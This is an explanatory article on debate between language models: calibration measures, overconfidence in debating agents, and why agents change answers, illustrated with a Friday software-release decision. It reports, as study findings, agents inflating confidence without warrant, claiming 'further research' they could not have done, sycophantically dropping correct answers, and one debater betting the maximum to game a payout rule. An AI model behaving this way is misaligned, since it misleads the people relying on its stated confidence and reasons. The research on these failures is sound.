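# Debate between language models: reducing overconfidence and keeping the final recommendation coherent

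## What is a debate between language models, and what should its conclusion achieve?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. In multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Each running copy is called an agent and has its own instructions and its own record of the exchange. Whoever runs the debate then turns the agents' last answers into a single result, most simply by majority vote.

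A single model can state a falsehood fluently and confidently, and a reader often cannot tell that it is false. If other agents criticise the answer, one of them may catch the mistake, and any disagreement between them is a reason for doubt. People who put a decision to several agents therefore hope for a coherent recommendation, and for a conclusion whose stated confidence matches how often similar conclusions have been right. Both goals need more precise definitions.

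### The standard procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the loop from which much later work starts. Each agent first answers the question alone. This is round 0: no agent has yet seen any other's answer. A controlling program then copies the other agents' full replies, reasoning included, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response that treats them as advice. In a single reply, each agent now has to check its peers' work and repair its own. The program passes the new replies round again and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer stands. (Du and colleagues count the independent answers as round 1, so their usual run of three agents and two rounds contains one revision.)

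The agents receive no outside information after the question, so any improvement has to come from reading one another's text. In one published example, they must find the number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One agent found it immediately and the other answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the mistaken agent corrected its count of rubies but not of emeralds, and answered 560. It reached 595 in the following round.

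The main tests used GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those of 2026. On a hundred questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, a lone agent got 63.9% right, a majority vote among six independent answers got 67.0%, and debate got 71.1%. On grade-school mathematics problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. The vote is the more useful comparison for debate because three agents answering twice also produce six answers. Each percentage is uncertain by about four points, so neither lead over voting is secure on its own, although debate also came out ahead on two further samples of the mathematics problems. Sharing reasoning seems to matter, since MMLU accuracy fell to 63.0%, no better than a lone agent's, when agents saw only one another's final answers.

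Getting the agents to agree was easier than getting them to answer correctly. On most tests, roughly nine in ten debates ended in agreement, but sometimes on a wrong answer. Prompting agents to give more weight to one another's opinions produced agreement sooner but lowered accuracy. When Du and colleagues asked agents how sure they were, the agents reported high confidence in every answer, even though copies of the same model tended to contradict one another on questions the model was uncertain about.

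"Debate" can also mean that models argue before a judge who may be unable to find or check the answer alone. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes this use, debate for oversight, from debate for answer generation, in which the agents must produce the answer themselves.

### A release on Friday

Suppose a software company has an update ready to release on Friday. If the update fails over the weekend, engineers must withdraw it (a rollback), which costs $50,000. Waiting until Monday costs $10,000, but the whole team will then be there to repair any fault cheaply. The company asks three agents whether to release on Friday. Each must give an answer, its reasons, and the probability that a Friday release would run until Monday without a rollback.

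Agent A answers "release" with 90% confidence because every automated test passed. Agent B also answers "release", with 85% confidence, because the last dozen updates of this size caused no trouble. Agent C answers "wait" with 60% confidence because the update changes the customer database in a way that engineers cannot quickly undo, and only one engineer is on call at the weekend.

The probability is for an event that somebody can check on Monday morning. The recommendation "release" has no answer key, so without such an event there would be nothing to score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the usual measures of confidence need only a confidence figure and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, but that nobody has settled how to define either for free-form text. A checkable event supplies both, unless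 the company waits, in which case it never learns how the Friday release would have gone.

### Measuring confidence

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A system is overconfident if its average stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. Both are properties of a long run of answers, so one bad weekend would not prove that Agent A's 90% was too high.

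A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help find its wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its overall level.

Researchers use a handful of measures for these properties. For the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and share right in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

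ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score has the advantage that a forecaster gains nothing by misreporting. If the true chance of being right is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on what the forecaster states, and it is zero when q = p. The second term is small when the true chances lie near 0 or 1, so a forecaster who can tell easy cases from hard ones also scores better.

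One measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5. Another measure, the accuracy-rejection curve, is closer to how a company would use confidence. It plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are discarded step by step, and it climbs quickly if wrong answers tend to have low confidence. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) applied it to classifiers that may decline a case. *CUSP* (2026), which studies uncertainty in groups of agents, summarizes the curve by the area under it. With ten answers and its method of summing, the highest possible area is 0.90.

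The example below shows how the measures can give different results. Three systems give the same ten yes-or-no answers about earlier updates, eight right and two wrong, but with different levels of confidence.

| | Bold | Flat | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in answers 1–5 (right) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Confidence in answers 6–8 (right) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Confidence in answers 9–10 (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
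| Share right | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean confidence | 0.972 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0.172 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Expected accuracy after dropping the two least confident | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Bold is accurate but overconfident. All its confidence figures fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, so its calibration error is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, 0.972 − 0.80 = 0.172. With bins half as wide, the two wrong answers would fall in a separate bin and the error would be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188. A calibration error therefore means little unless the bins are reported with it. Almost all of Bold's Brier score comes from the two confident mistakes, which contribute 0.81 each. Still, Bold gives every correct answer a higher confidence than either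 wrong one, so a user who had learned to distrust anything below 95% would catch both errors.

Flat is calibrated but uninformative. Its eight right answers score 0.04 each and its two wrong ones 0.64 each, for an average of 0.160. This is almost exactly the same as Bold's score, though Bold has the opposite fault, so a Brier score alone doesn't show what is wrong with a system. Graded is also calibrated, but its confidence varies with the difficulty of the question, and it has the best Brier score of the three.

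Bold's fault is easier to repair than Flat's. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) rescale a debate system's confidence with a single factor fitted to earlier answers. This changes the level of the confidence scores but keeps their order. It could not help Flat, because its ten scores are all the same and have no order to keep.

Real models can be overconfident, like Bold. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry, state its chance of resolving each, and then try to resolve them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its mean forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% on every problem. Its forecasts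 still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. There were only nine successes, and the model had kept only problems that it rated at 50% or better, which favours problems whose chances it overestimated. Even so, the gap between its forecasts and its results seems far too wide for selection alone to explain.

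A more accurate system also does not always judge its own confidence better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 200 four-option questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the models did worse. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of questions correctly and scored 0.103. A human volunteer answered only 70.5% correctly but scored nearly the same, 0.105, by expressing more doubt where it was warranted.

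### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, a 2026 study of why debating agents change their answers, uses a round 0 prompt that asks for reasoning, a position and a certainty from 0 to 100, for example. This works with any model, but the stated certainty is generated text like the rest of the answer, and the wording of the prompt can influence it.

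Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead read the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The mean probability of the answer's words was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers by probability also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether stated confidence or word probability had the better AUROC. The paper did not study debate, but in a debate the other agents' replies come before every new answer after round 0, so a rise in word probability need not reflect a better-founded answer.

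Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times, independently, and take the share of replies that give the most common answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared this with stated confidence in three models that reason at length before answering. On mathematics, stated confidence from a single sample had an AUROC of 0.713. With eight samples, average stated confidence reached 0.814 and agreement reached 0.794. An equal mix of the two signals reached 0.842 with only two samples. Del and colleagues measured only how well the signals ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, because neither signal can be trusted as a probability. The samples were also generated independently, so their agreement is a different kind of evidence from agreement among debaters who have read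 one another's replies.

### Drift and coherence

Stance drift occurs when an agent or group changes its position over the rounds of a debate without new evidence or a sound argument to explain the change. A change can be drift even if the new position is correct. Du and colleagues print an exchange in which one agent says that the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez was born in Spain and another says Cuba, which is correct. In the next round both say Cuba, and both credit "further research", though the procedure gave them no means of doing any. The first agent's move from Spain to Cuba is still drift, and an agent that changes its answer for no reason can as easily change from a correct answer to a wrong one.

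*Stance Drift* (2026) uses the term in a related sense, for models that fail to preserve a position while putting it into words for someone else. It reports that models sometimes mistook a cautiously worded argument in favour for an argument against. In a debate, if one agent wrote "release, though the database change worries me", another could likewise summarise that agent as opposing the release.

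A transcript rarely settles why an agent changed its position. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) lists the rival explanations: the agent may have accepted evidence, slipped out of its assigned role, echoed its partner, or responded to a change in its prompt. It also helps to separate an agent's answer from its reasons. In one of Qian's debates, on whether university matters more for boys than for girls, both agents rejected the claim from the start. One then conceded that it had been wrong to call university a fundamental right, but it still rejected the claim.

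A coherent recommendation answers the original question, follows from the reasons given for it and doesn't contradict itself. In the Friday case, "invest in better tests" doesn't answer the company's question about Friday. "Release on Friday, since nobody could undo the database change before Monday" doesn't follow from the reason given, which is a reason not to release on Friday.

A debate's final recommendation can also contradict itself when no agent has made a mistake in reasoning. If a rollback costs $50,000 and a delay costs $10,000, releasing is the cheaper choice only if the chance of a trouble-free weekend exceeds 80%. Agents A and B put the chance above 80% and answer "release", while C puts it below 80% and answers "wait". The majority answer is therefore "release", but the average of the three probabilities is 78.3%, which at these costs means "wait". A program that printed the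 majority answer beside the average probability would recommend a release that the probability doesn't justify.

### Why the two aims pull against each other

Debate can lower unjustified confidence only if agents are willing to revise their positions. Agent A, for example, must be able to lower its confidence from 90% after reading about the database. But a coherent conclusion also requires agents to keep their positions unless they have a reason to change them. Otherwise, the final text will combine reasons from one round with an answer from another. Telling agents to be open-minded encourages them to change positions without a reason, while telling them to stand firm preserves any overconfidence they had in round 0.

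Yang and colleagues treat the two demands as separate settings. Their program, the Belief Engine, keeps an agent's stance outside the language model, as a running sum on the log-odds scale. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale.) Each recorded argument adds ± ln(1 + s × g) to the sum, where s is the argument's strength from 0 to 1. The weight g is called "anchoring" for the arguments an agent starts with and "uptake" for those it meets later. The program converts the sum into a stance between −1 (against) and +1 (for).

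Suppose an agent starts with two arguments for release, of strengths 0.8 and 0.6, and with anchoring at 1. Its stance is +0.48. It then meets the database objection, which has strength 0.9. Its stance falls to +0.21 if uptake is 1, but only to +0.42 if uptake is 0.2. In both cases, anyone can trace the change to that objection. The program computes the stance and gives it to the model, so the design provides little evidence about how unaided models revise their views. It does show that an agent can be open to new arguments without being unstable, provided that every revision has a recorded reason.

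The tension also eases if agents can revise the answer and the probability separately. Agent A may read C's objection and drop from 90% to 82% while still advising release, which is consistent with the company's costs. A firm answer also doesn't require high confidence. If the debate ends with a shared estimate of 70% that a Friday release will go well, the expected cost of that release is 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000, against $10,000 for waiting. The conclusion can then recommend waiting until Monday without hedging, and also say that a Friday release would probably have gone well.

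Other professions that give advice under uncertainty make similar distinctions. Under *ICD 203*, the analytic standard of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, analysts state the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the basis for that judgment. Agents B and C could both say 70%, B from a dozen past releases and C from a guess about one database, and a manager would want to know what each estimate was based on. In medicine, the GRADE system rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. The two ratings are still related. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* warns panels against strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence, because a panel that is unsure of the benefits and harms can seldom be sure which outweighs the other. The same limit applies to the Friday advice. "Wait" can be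 firm at 70% because the costs are known and the estimate is well below the 80% threshold. If the agents could defend any estimate from 60% to 90%, the recommendation should still name one course, but add that a better estimate of the rollback risk could reverse it.

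## Does arguing make language models more or less sure of themselves?

An agent that reads a good objection to its answer should usually become less sure of it. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that models instead became more confident as the debate went on. Evidence from debates about checkable answers is more mixed, and two research groups report that confidence matched accuracy better after agents had exchanged arguments. The results seem to differ largely because of what the agents had to estimate and how the procedure collected their estimates.

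### Bets on winning a debate

Prasad and Nguyen ran formal two-sided debates among ten models from early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They adapted six policy motions from a schools debating championship. One motion proposed a single carbon trading market for the G20 countries instead of separate national carbon taxes.

Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. In each round, both sides wrote at the same time and could read only the speeches from earlier rounds. After every speech, each debater placed a bet from 0 to 100 representing its chance of winning and explained the figure in private notes.

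Each of the four conditions had 60 debates. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told so.

| Condition | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Rise (points) | Debates with both closing bets above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 10.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 | 35.0% |
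| Copies, with a note that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 7.1 | 0% |
| Copies, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 10.7 | 33.3% |

One side wins and the other loses, so if the first side's chance of winning is p, the second side's is 1 − p. Two bets above 50% add up to more than 100%, and at least one of them must be too high. The average size of the error follows as well. If the bets are a and b, they exceed the true chances by an average of

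[(a − p) + (b − (1 − p))] ÷ 2 = (a + b − 1) ÷ 2

The unknown p cancels out, so overconfidence can be measured without knowing who won or who deserved to win. In debates between different models, the average bet was 22.9 percentage points too high at the opening and 33.3 points too high at the close. In all 60 of these debates, both sides' final bets were above 50%.

Prasad and Nguyen call such pairs of bets a logical impossibility, which is a little too strong for any single debate. Each debater bets after seeing its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so both can reasonably expect to win, like two card players who each hold a good hand. Over many debates, however, exactly half of all debaters win, so calibrated bets must average 50%. A weak speech from the other side is likewise a good reason to raise a bet, but it can't justify the rise on both sides, because they can't both have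 faced the weaker speaker.

The averages hide differences between models. Against other models, Gemma 3 27B rose from 67.5% to 88.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash slipped from 65.4% to 64.0%. Among models that knew their exact chance, the average rose from 50% to 57.1%, but it started at 50% partly because Gemini 2.0 Flash bet only 36.3% and Qwen-Max 43.3%. Those two then rose by about 18 points each, accounting for half of the average rise across the ten models. Part of their rise corrected bets that had been too low, although Qwen-Max overshot and ended at 61.7%. The model o3-mini opened and closed at exactly 50%.

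### What a bet on winning measures

Prasad and Nguyen assigned each debater a side and had it bet on whether it would win, which is different from whether it believed the motion was right. Suppose the software company has Agent A argue for a Friday release and Agent C argue for waiting, in front of a judge. If each gives itself an 83% chance of persuading the judge, at least one is overconfident as an advocate, but neither has estimated the risk to the database. Agent A could expect to win and still put the chance of a trouble-free weekend at 60%.

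The instructions also pushed the debaters to argue for their own victory. The rebuttal template had the headings "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win", and the closing template asked them to explain why any lost points did not matter. The debaters placed their bets right after writing this. The bets rose less when Prasad and Nguyen changed the instructions. When debaters facing a copy of themselves also had to consider why the opponent could win, their average bet rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%, about 3 points instead of 11. The rise was 5.7 points when models were told to reason from other people's perspectives, and 6.7 when they were falsely told that the opponent was highly skilled.

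So a large part of the rise in confidence probably comes from preparing only one side of the argument, rather than from facing an opponent. The overall level of confidence was harder to reduce. Even with the most effective prompt, the closing bets were 20 points too high for a contest between identical models.

The experiment also lacks a reflection control, a comparison run in which agents reconsider for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. Here, a debater would write three speeches for its side with no opponent. Without this control, the experiment cannot rule out that writing the speeches pushed the bets up and reading the other side kept them from rising further.

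The betting rule is another weakness. Prasad and Nguyen had the models think of their bets as sums of money. Under the rules they later gave to a model that checked the bets, a winner received its own bet plus its opponent's, and a loser forfeited its own. If "received" means a gain of both sums, a debater with chance p of winning and bet b can expect (2p − 1)b, plus an amount that doesn't depend on b. It does best by betting everything when p is above 50% and nothing when it is below, so this rule, unlike the Brier score, doesn't reward an honest figure. One debater facing its own copy decided to bet "the maximum amount to get the max dividend". Such reasoning seems to have been uncommon, though. The checking model judged that only 3.1% of bets between different models, and 11.6% of private bets between copies, were higher than the confidence in the debater's own notes.

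Nobody knows who really won these debates. Prasad and Nguyen tried a jury of six AI judges, but it was unanimous in only 38.3% of cases and favoured the opposition in 71.7%, for no reason they could find. The average overconfidence doesn't depend on the verdicts, because the two sides' chances of winning always add up to 100%. Discrimination, meaning whether a debater bets more in the debates it deserved to win, does depend on them. A debater that is 30 points too confident on average might still do this, but this experiment can't show whether any did.

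### Confidence in answers that can be checked

No one seems to have directly repeated the betting experiment on 2026 models. The closest later evidence comes from debates in which agents had to answer a question and say how sure they were.

In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. Neither gave a confidence below 60%, and their confidence in the answer they agreed on was much higher than their confidence at the start. A model that gave up its answer often became more confident in its opponent's, while one that defended its answer did not become less confident. This looks like the pattern in the bets, but here the rise could be justified, because two models that agree after an argument may be right more often than either was alone. Whether they became overconfident depends on how often the agreed answers were right.

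There is fairly clear evidence that debate leaves small models overconfident. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested three models of seven to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Ten copies of each model answered hard mathematics and science questions over three rounds. From the second round on, each copy read the other nine's answers, confidence figures and shortened reasons. After debate, average stated confidence ranged from about 85% to 99%, while accuracy ranged from 14% to 60%. Debate was no more accurate than a reflection control, in which each copy reconsidered its answers alone, so any confidence that debate added over the control was unwarranted.

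*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) used a far stronger model, GPT-5.5 Chat. Three agents, told to act as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged whether a given text supported a claim. Each agent first gave a verdict and a confidence figure on its own (round 0), then read the others' arguments and answered again. Ji ran each of 1,950 examples from six fact-checking datasets in all six possible speaking orders.

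The agents' confidence after reading the arguments correlated strongly with their confidence at round 0 (+0.69), but only weakly with whether their verdicts were right (+0.10). Squaring these correlations shows that confidence at round 0 accounts for about 48% of the variation in later confidence, and correctness for about 1%. Verdicts with a confidence between 60% and 70% were right 62.9% of the time, while those with 90% or more were right only about 58% of the time.

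Agents that learn almost nothing from a debate should hardly change their confidence. Ji's agents all had the same evidence, and their second answers added little. On a scale of difference in meaning, where 0 means no difference, the typical second-round argument was only 0.068 away from what the agents had already written. But the confidence they kept was a poor signal from the start. At round 0 its AUROC was 0.535, barely better than chance.

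The debate did raise AUROC to 0.606, a small gain in discrimination. The arguments may not have caused this gain, since Del and colleagues improved discrimination just by asking a model the same question several times, and Ji ran no reflection control. These figures also don't show whether average confidence rose or fell. Ji also found that, in a sample of 3,000 rationales, the amount of hedging had practically no correlation with stated confidence or with correctness, so hedging in the agents' prose is a poor guide to either.

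An agent's role in a debate may also affect how well its confidence predicts the quality of its reasoning. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) compared two roles in debates about scoring student essays, measuring confidence by the probability that the model assigned to its own words. One GPT-4o-mini agent, the Constructor, argued that an essay deserved a score in a certain range, and another, the Auditor, looked for weaknesses in that argument. GPT-5-mini then graded both agents' reasoning for following instructions, justifying claims and using evidence from the essay. The average correlation between word probabilities and these grades was 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. Word probabilities were also better at detecting seriously flawed reasoning, such as invented evidence, in the Constructor (AUROC 0.804) than in the Auditor (0.634).

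Keramati and colleagues suggest that a supporting argument is more predictable than a criticism, because a critic has many possible objections to choose from. If that is right, low word probabilities in Agent C's objection to the release would be a weaker sign of bad reasoning than in Agent A's case for it. The reported correlations are probably too high for both roles, because each is the strongest that Keramati and colleagues found after trying many ways of summarising the word probabilities. The grades come from a single model and measure the quality of the reasoning, which may differ from whether the final score was right. The Auditor also always wrote after reading the Constructor's text, and Kim and Kang's results show that earlier text can shift word probabilities even when the answer stays the same.

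### Procedures that improved calibration

*Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces Collaborative Calibration, an exchange of arguments designed to produce better confidence figures. It ran on GPT-3.5 and other models of that period, so its numbers are now of historical interest, but the procedure differs from a competitive debate in useful ways.

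Six agents, running on three models, first answered alone. They used different methods, such as reasoning step by step, writing a short program or first recalling background knowledge. The researchers chose the mix for each task by testing the methods' confidence on practice questions. The system then grouped equivalent answers and assigned them to new GPT-3.5 agents to defend, in proportion to how many of the original agents had given each answer. The new agents wrote short arguments, rated one another's, and used a search tool to check premises they were unsure of.

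Next, each agent read one argument for its position and one against it, along with the ratings and the number of agents on either side. It could then change its answer, and it had to explain whether it would adjust its confidence. It gave the confidence figure afterwards, in response to a separate prompt. The final result was the majority answer, with the agents' average confidence.

The main comparison was with six independent answers from GPT-3.5, without any exchange. Lower is better throughout.

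| Task | ECE, independent | ECE, after exchange | Brier, independent | Brier, after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.657 | 0.086 | 0.620 | 0.213 |
| Working out dates | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.162 | 0.130 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| Science questions | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.094 | 0.129 |
| Trivia | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Business ethics | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.201 | 0.203 |

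Calibration error was lower on five of the six tasks, but the Brier score was worse on four, including the ambiguous and the science questions, where calibration improved. On those questions, confidence probably moved closer to the share of right answers, but the answers were less accurate or the confidence separated right from wrong less well. A company that needs to know which recommendations to distrust might prefer the independent answers on those tasks. The large improvement in mathematics is due in large part to a poor starting point. A rival method that simply averaged the stated confidence of repeated samples reached 0.093 there, almost as good as debate's 0.086.

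For trivia, Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues also compared confidence before and after the agents argued, and both measures improved. This is the most direct evidence that arguing helped, but two other things changed between the measurements. The earlier answers came from agents running on three different models, while the agents that argued all ran on GPT-3.5. Confidence for one of the three models had also been taken from word probabilities, whereas afterwards every agent stated a number.

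*Refine and Align* (Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) adapted the procedure to questions about images. Four small models that can read images answered first, each with its own style of prompt. A second group of agents, all running on Microsoft's Phi-4, then defended the candidate answers, read arguments for and against, and answered again. Confidence was calculated from word probabilities, and the final confidence was the average among agents that supported the winning answer.

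On yes-or-no questions about medical scans, calibration error was 0.375 for one of the four models, Gemma 3 4B, and 0.146 for the whole procedure. On school science questions, it was 0.396 for Gemma and 0.270 for the procedure. Pandey and colleagues also fine-tuned the agents for calibration, which brought further gains, but those came from the training.

On the medical scans, the comparison with Gemma favors the debate. Phi-4 alone had a calibration error of 0.134, already slightly lower than the debate's, and it produced all the final answers, so the improvement over Gemma could come from the change of model. On the science questions, the procedure had a lower calibration error than all four models, and a much lower one than Phi-4, but that need not mean it was less certain. Gemma was right 71% of the time, so even if it had been certain of every answer, overconfidence could have produced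 an error of at most 0.29. At least a quarter of its actual error of 0.396 must therefore have come from confidence that was too low. The full procedure was right 72.8% of the time. With total certainty, it would have had an error of 0.272, almost the same as the 0.270 that Pandey and colleagues report. The agents may well have become more certain, and better calibrated only because some were underconfident at first.

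### Why the results point in different directions

Prasad and Nguyen's debaters had to stay on their assigned side. They could respond to a convincing opponent only by lowering their bet, which they placed right after writing an explanation of why they were winning. In Collaborative Calibration and its adaptation to images, agents also began by defending a position they had not chosen, but they could then abandon it, and their confidence was measured on their final answer. An agent that switches from a weak answer to a strong one can become both more confident and better calibrated. Being assigned a side therefore doesn't seem enough by itself to inflate confidence.

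Having models read both sides before stating their confidence has better experimental support than any other feature of a debate. When Prasad and Nguyen added an instruction to consider the opponent's case, keeping the models and motions the same, confidence rose by 3 points instead of 11. In Collaborative Calibration, every agent saw an argument against its own position and explained why it was adjusting its confidence before giving the new figure. But no experiment has separated the effect of the opposing argument from the effect of asking for confidence in a separate step. Group agreement can also raise confidence. In the published reasons, one agent proposed going above its original 60% partly because the group agreed with it, although all the agents in the group ran on the same model.

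The agents in the two calibration procedures also had more to learn from one another. They began with answers from different models, and Collaborative Calibration added short programs and searches. Ji's three agents shared one model and one set of evidence. An objection based on a search result can give an agent a reason to revise its confidence that it can't get from hearing the same evidence reworded.

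Part of the improvement may come from averaging rather than argument, since averaging pulls extreme figures towards the middle even if the agents ignore each other. In the Friday case, the plain average of the three round 0 estimates is 78.3%, which is already low enough to mean waiting until Monday. The rule that Pandey and colleagues used would leave out Agent C, who had doubts, and count only the two agents in favour of release. It would give 87.5%, and the company would release on Friday.

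## Why do agents change their answers, and when is a change a mistake?

Suppose Agent C, which advised waiting until Monday, reads the other two replies and switches to "release". It will probably give a reason, but at least four things could have caused the switch. C may have changed its answer only because the program prompted it a second time. It may have followed the other two answers without weighing the reasons for them. A's or B's reasons may have persuaded it. Or the program may have given A's and B's replies more weight by introducing the two agents as, say, senior engineers.

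It helps to have separate terms for why an agent changed its answer and whether the change was an improvement. Instability is when an agent changes its answer after reconsidering alone. Conformity is when an agent switches to a peer's answer but would have kept its own if it had reconsidered alone. A correction is a change from a wrong answer to a right one, whatever the cause, so a switch caused by conformity can also be a correction.

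*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) uses the term sycophancy for both a cause and its result. It defines sycophancy between debaters as excessive agreement that puts harmony above the purpose of the debate, as when an agent abandons a correct answer to match an incorrect one. This failure is real, but nobody could have identified it in the Friday debate before Monday. Conformity is easier to measure because researchers can run the same agent with and without its peers.

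### Being asked again

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues made this comparison with five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The copies first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of those lacked later records, which left 1,040 disputed questions and 5,200 answers to follow.

Each agent then answered each disputed question again in three separate runs, all starting from the same round 0 answer. In the reflection run, it saw only its own earlier answer. In another run, it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in the last, it saw their reasoning as well. Every prompt asked the agent to reconsider, and none mentioned a majority or indicated who was reliable.

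In the reflection run, where agents reconsidered alone, they changed 37.0% of their answers. The share rose to 46.9% when they could see their peers' answers and to 50.6% when they could also read the reasoning. Of the 2,436 changes agents made when they could see only their peers' answers, 1,342 were in cases where the agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Without the reflection run, a researcher might have credited all 2,436 changes to the peers.

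The table assigns each changed answer to the weakest influence that was enough to move it.

| What moved the agent | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers, after it held firm alone | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasons, after it held firm in both other runs | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

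Of the remaining answers, 1,687 stayed the same in all three runs and 143 followed some other pattern.

How often a model changes its answer depends partly on the wording of the prompt. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after a request to reconsider, perhaps because the word "reconsider" suggests that something was wrong. The choice of model matters even more. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made this model more stable.

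### Following the others' answers

Of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when they reconsidered alone, they changed 960 (29.3%) after seeing their peers' answers without any reasons. Of these changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 made a right answer wrong, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another, for a net gain of 54 right answers.

Some of these switches are probably due to chance rather than conformity. GPT-4o can answer an identical prompt differently, and on the science questions its repeated round 0 answers differed in 22.4% of comparisons. An agent could therefore keep its answer in its single reflection run and change it in the next run for reasons unrelated to its peers. Conversely, peers may have swayed some of the agents that the table counts as unstable.

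Conformity sounds like a fault, but following the others can be reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of three agents is right with probability p, independently of the others. If one agent finds itself outvoted by two, its chance of being right is

p(1 − p)² ÷ [p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p)] = 1 − p

An agent that is right 70% of the time should then give its own answer only a 30% chance of being right, even if the others offer no reasons. The argument weakens when agents tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model do. Still, Hao and colleagues' figures suggest that having no peer in agreement was a sign of error. Of the agents in that position that had held firm alone, 98 were right and at least 178 were wrong.

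Of those 98, 68.4% switched to a wrong answer when they saw the other answers, and 95.9% did when they also read the others' reasons. Agents with three peers on their side gave up a right answer only about 6% of the time in either run. On Friday, Agent C is in the isolated agent's position. If it alone has noticed the danger to the database, the usual exchange of replies does little to protect its objection.

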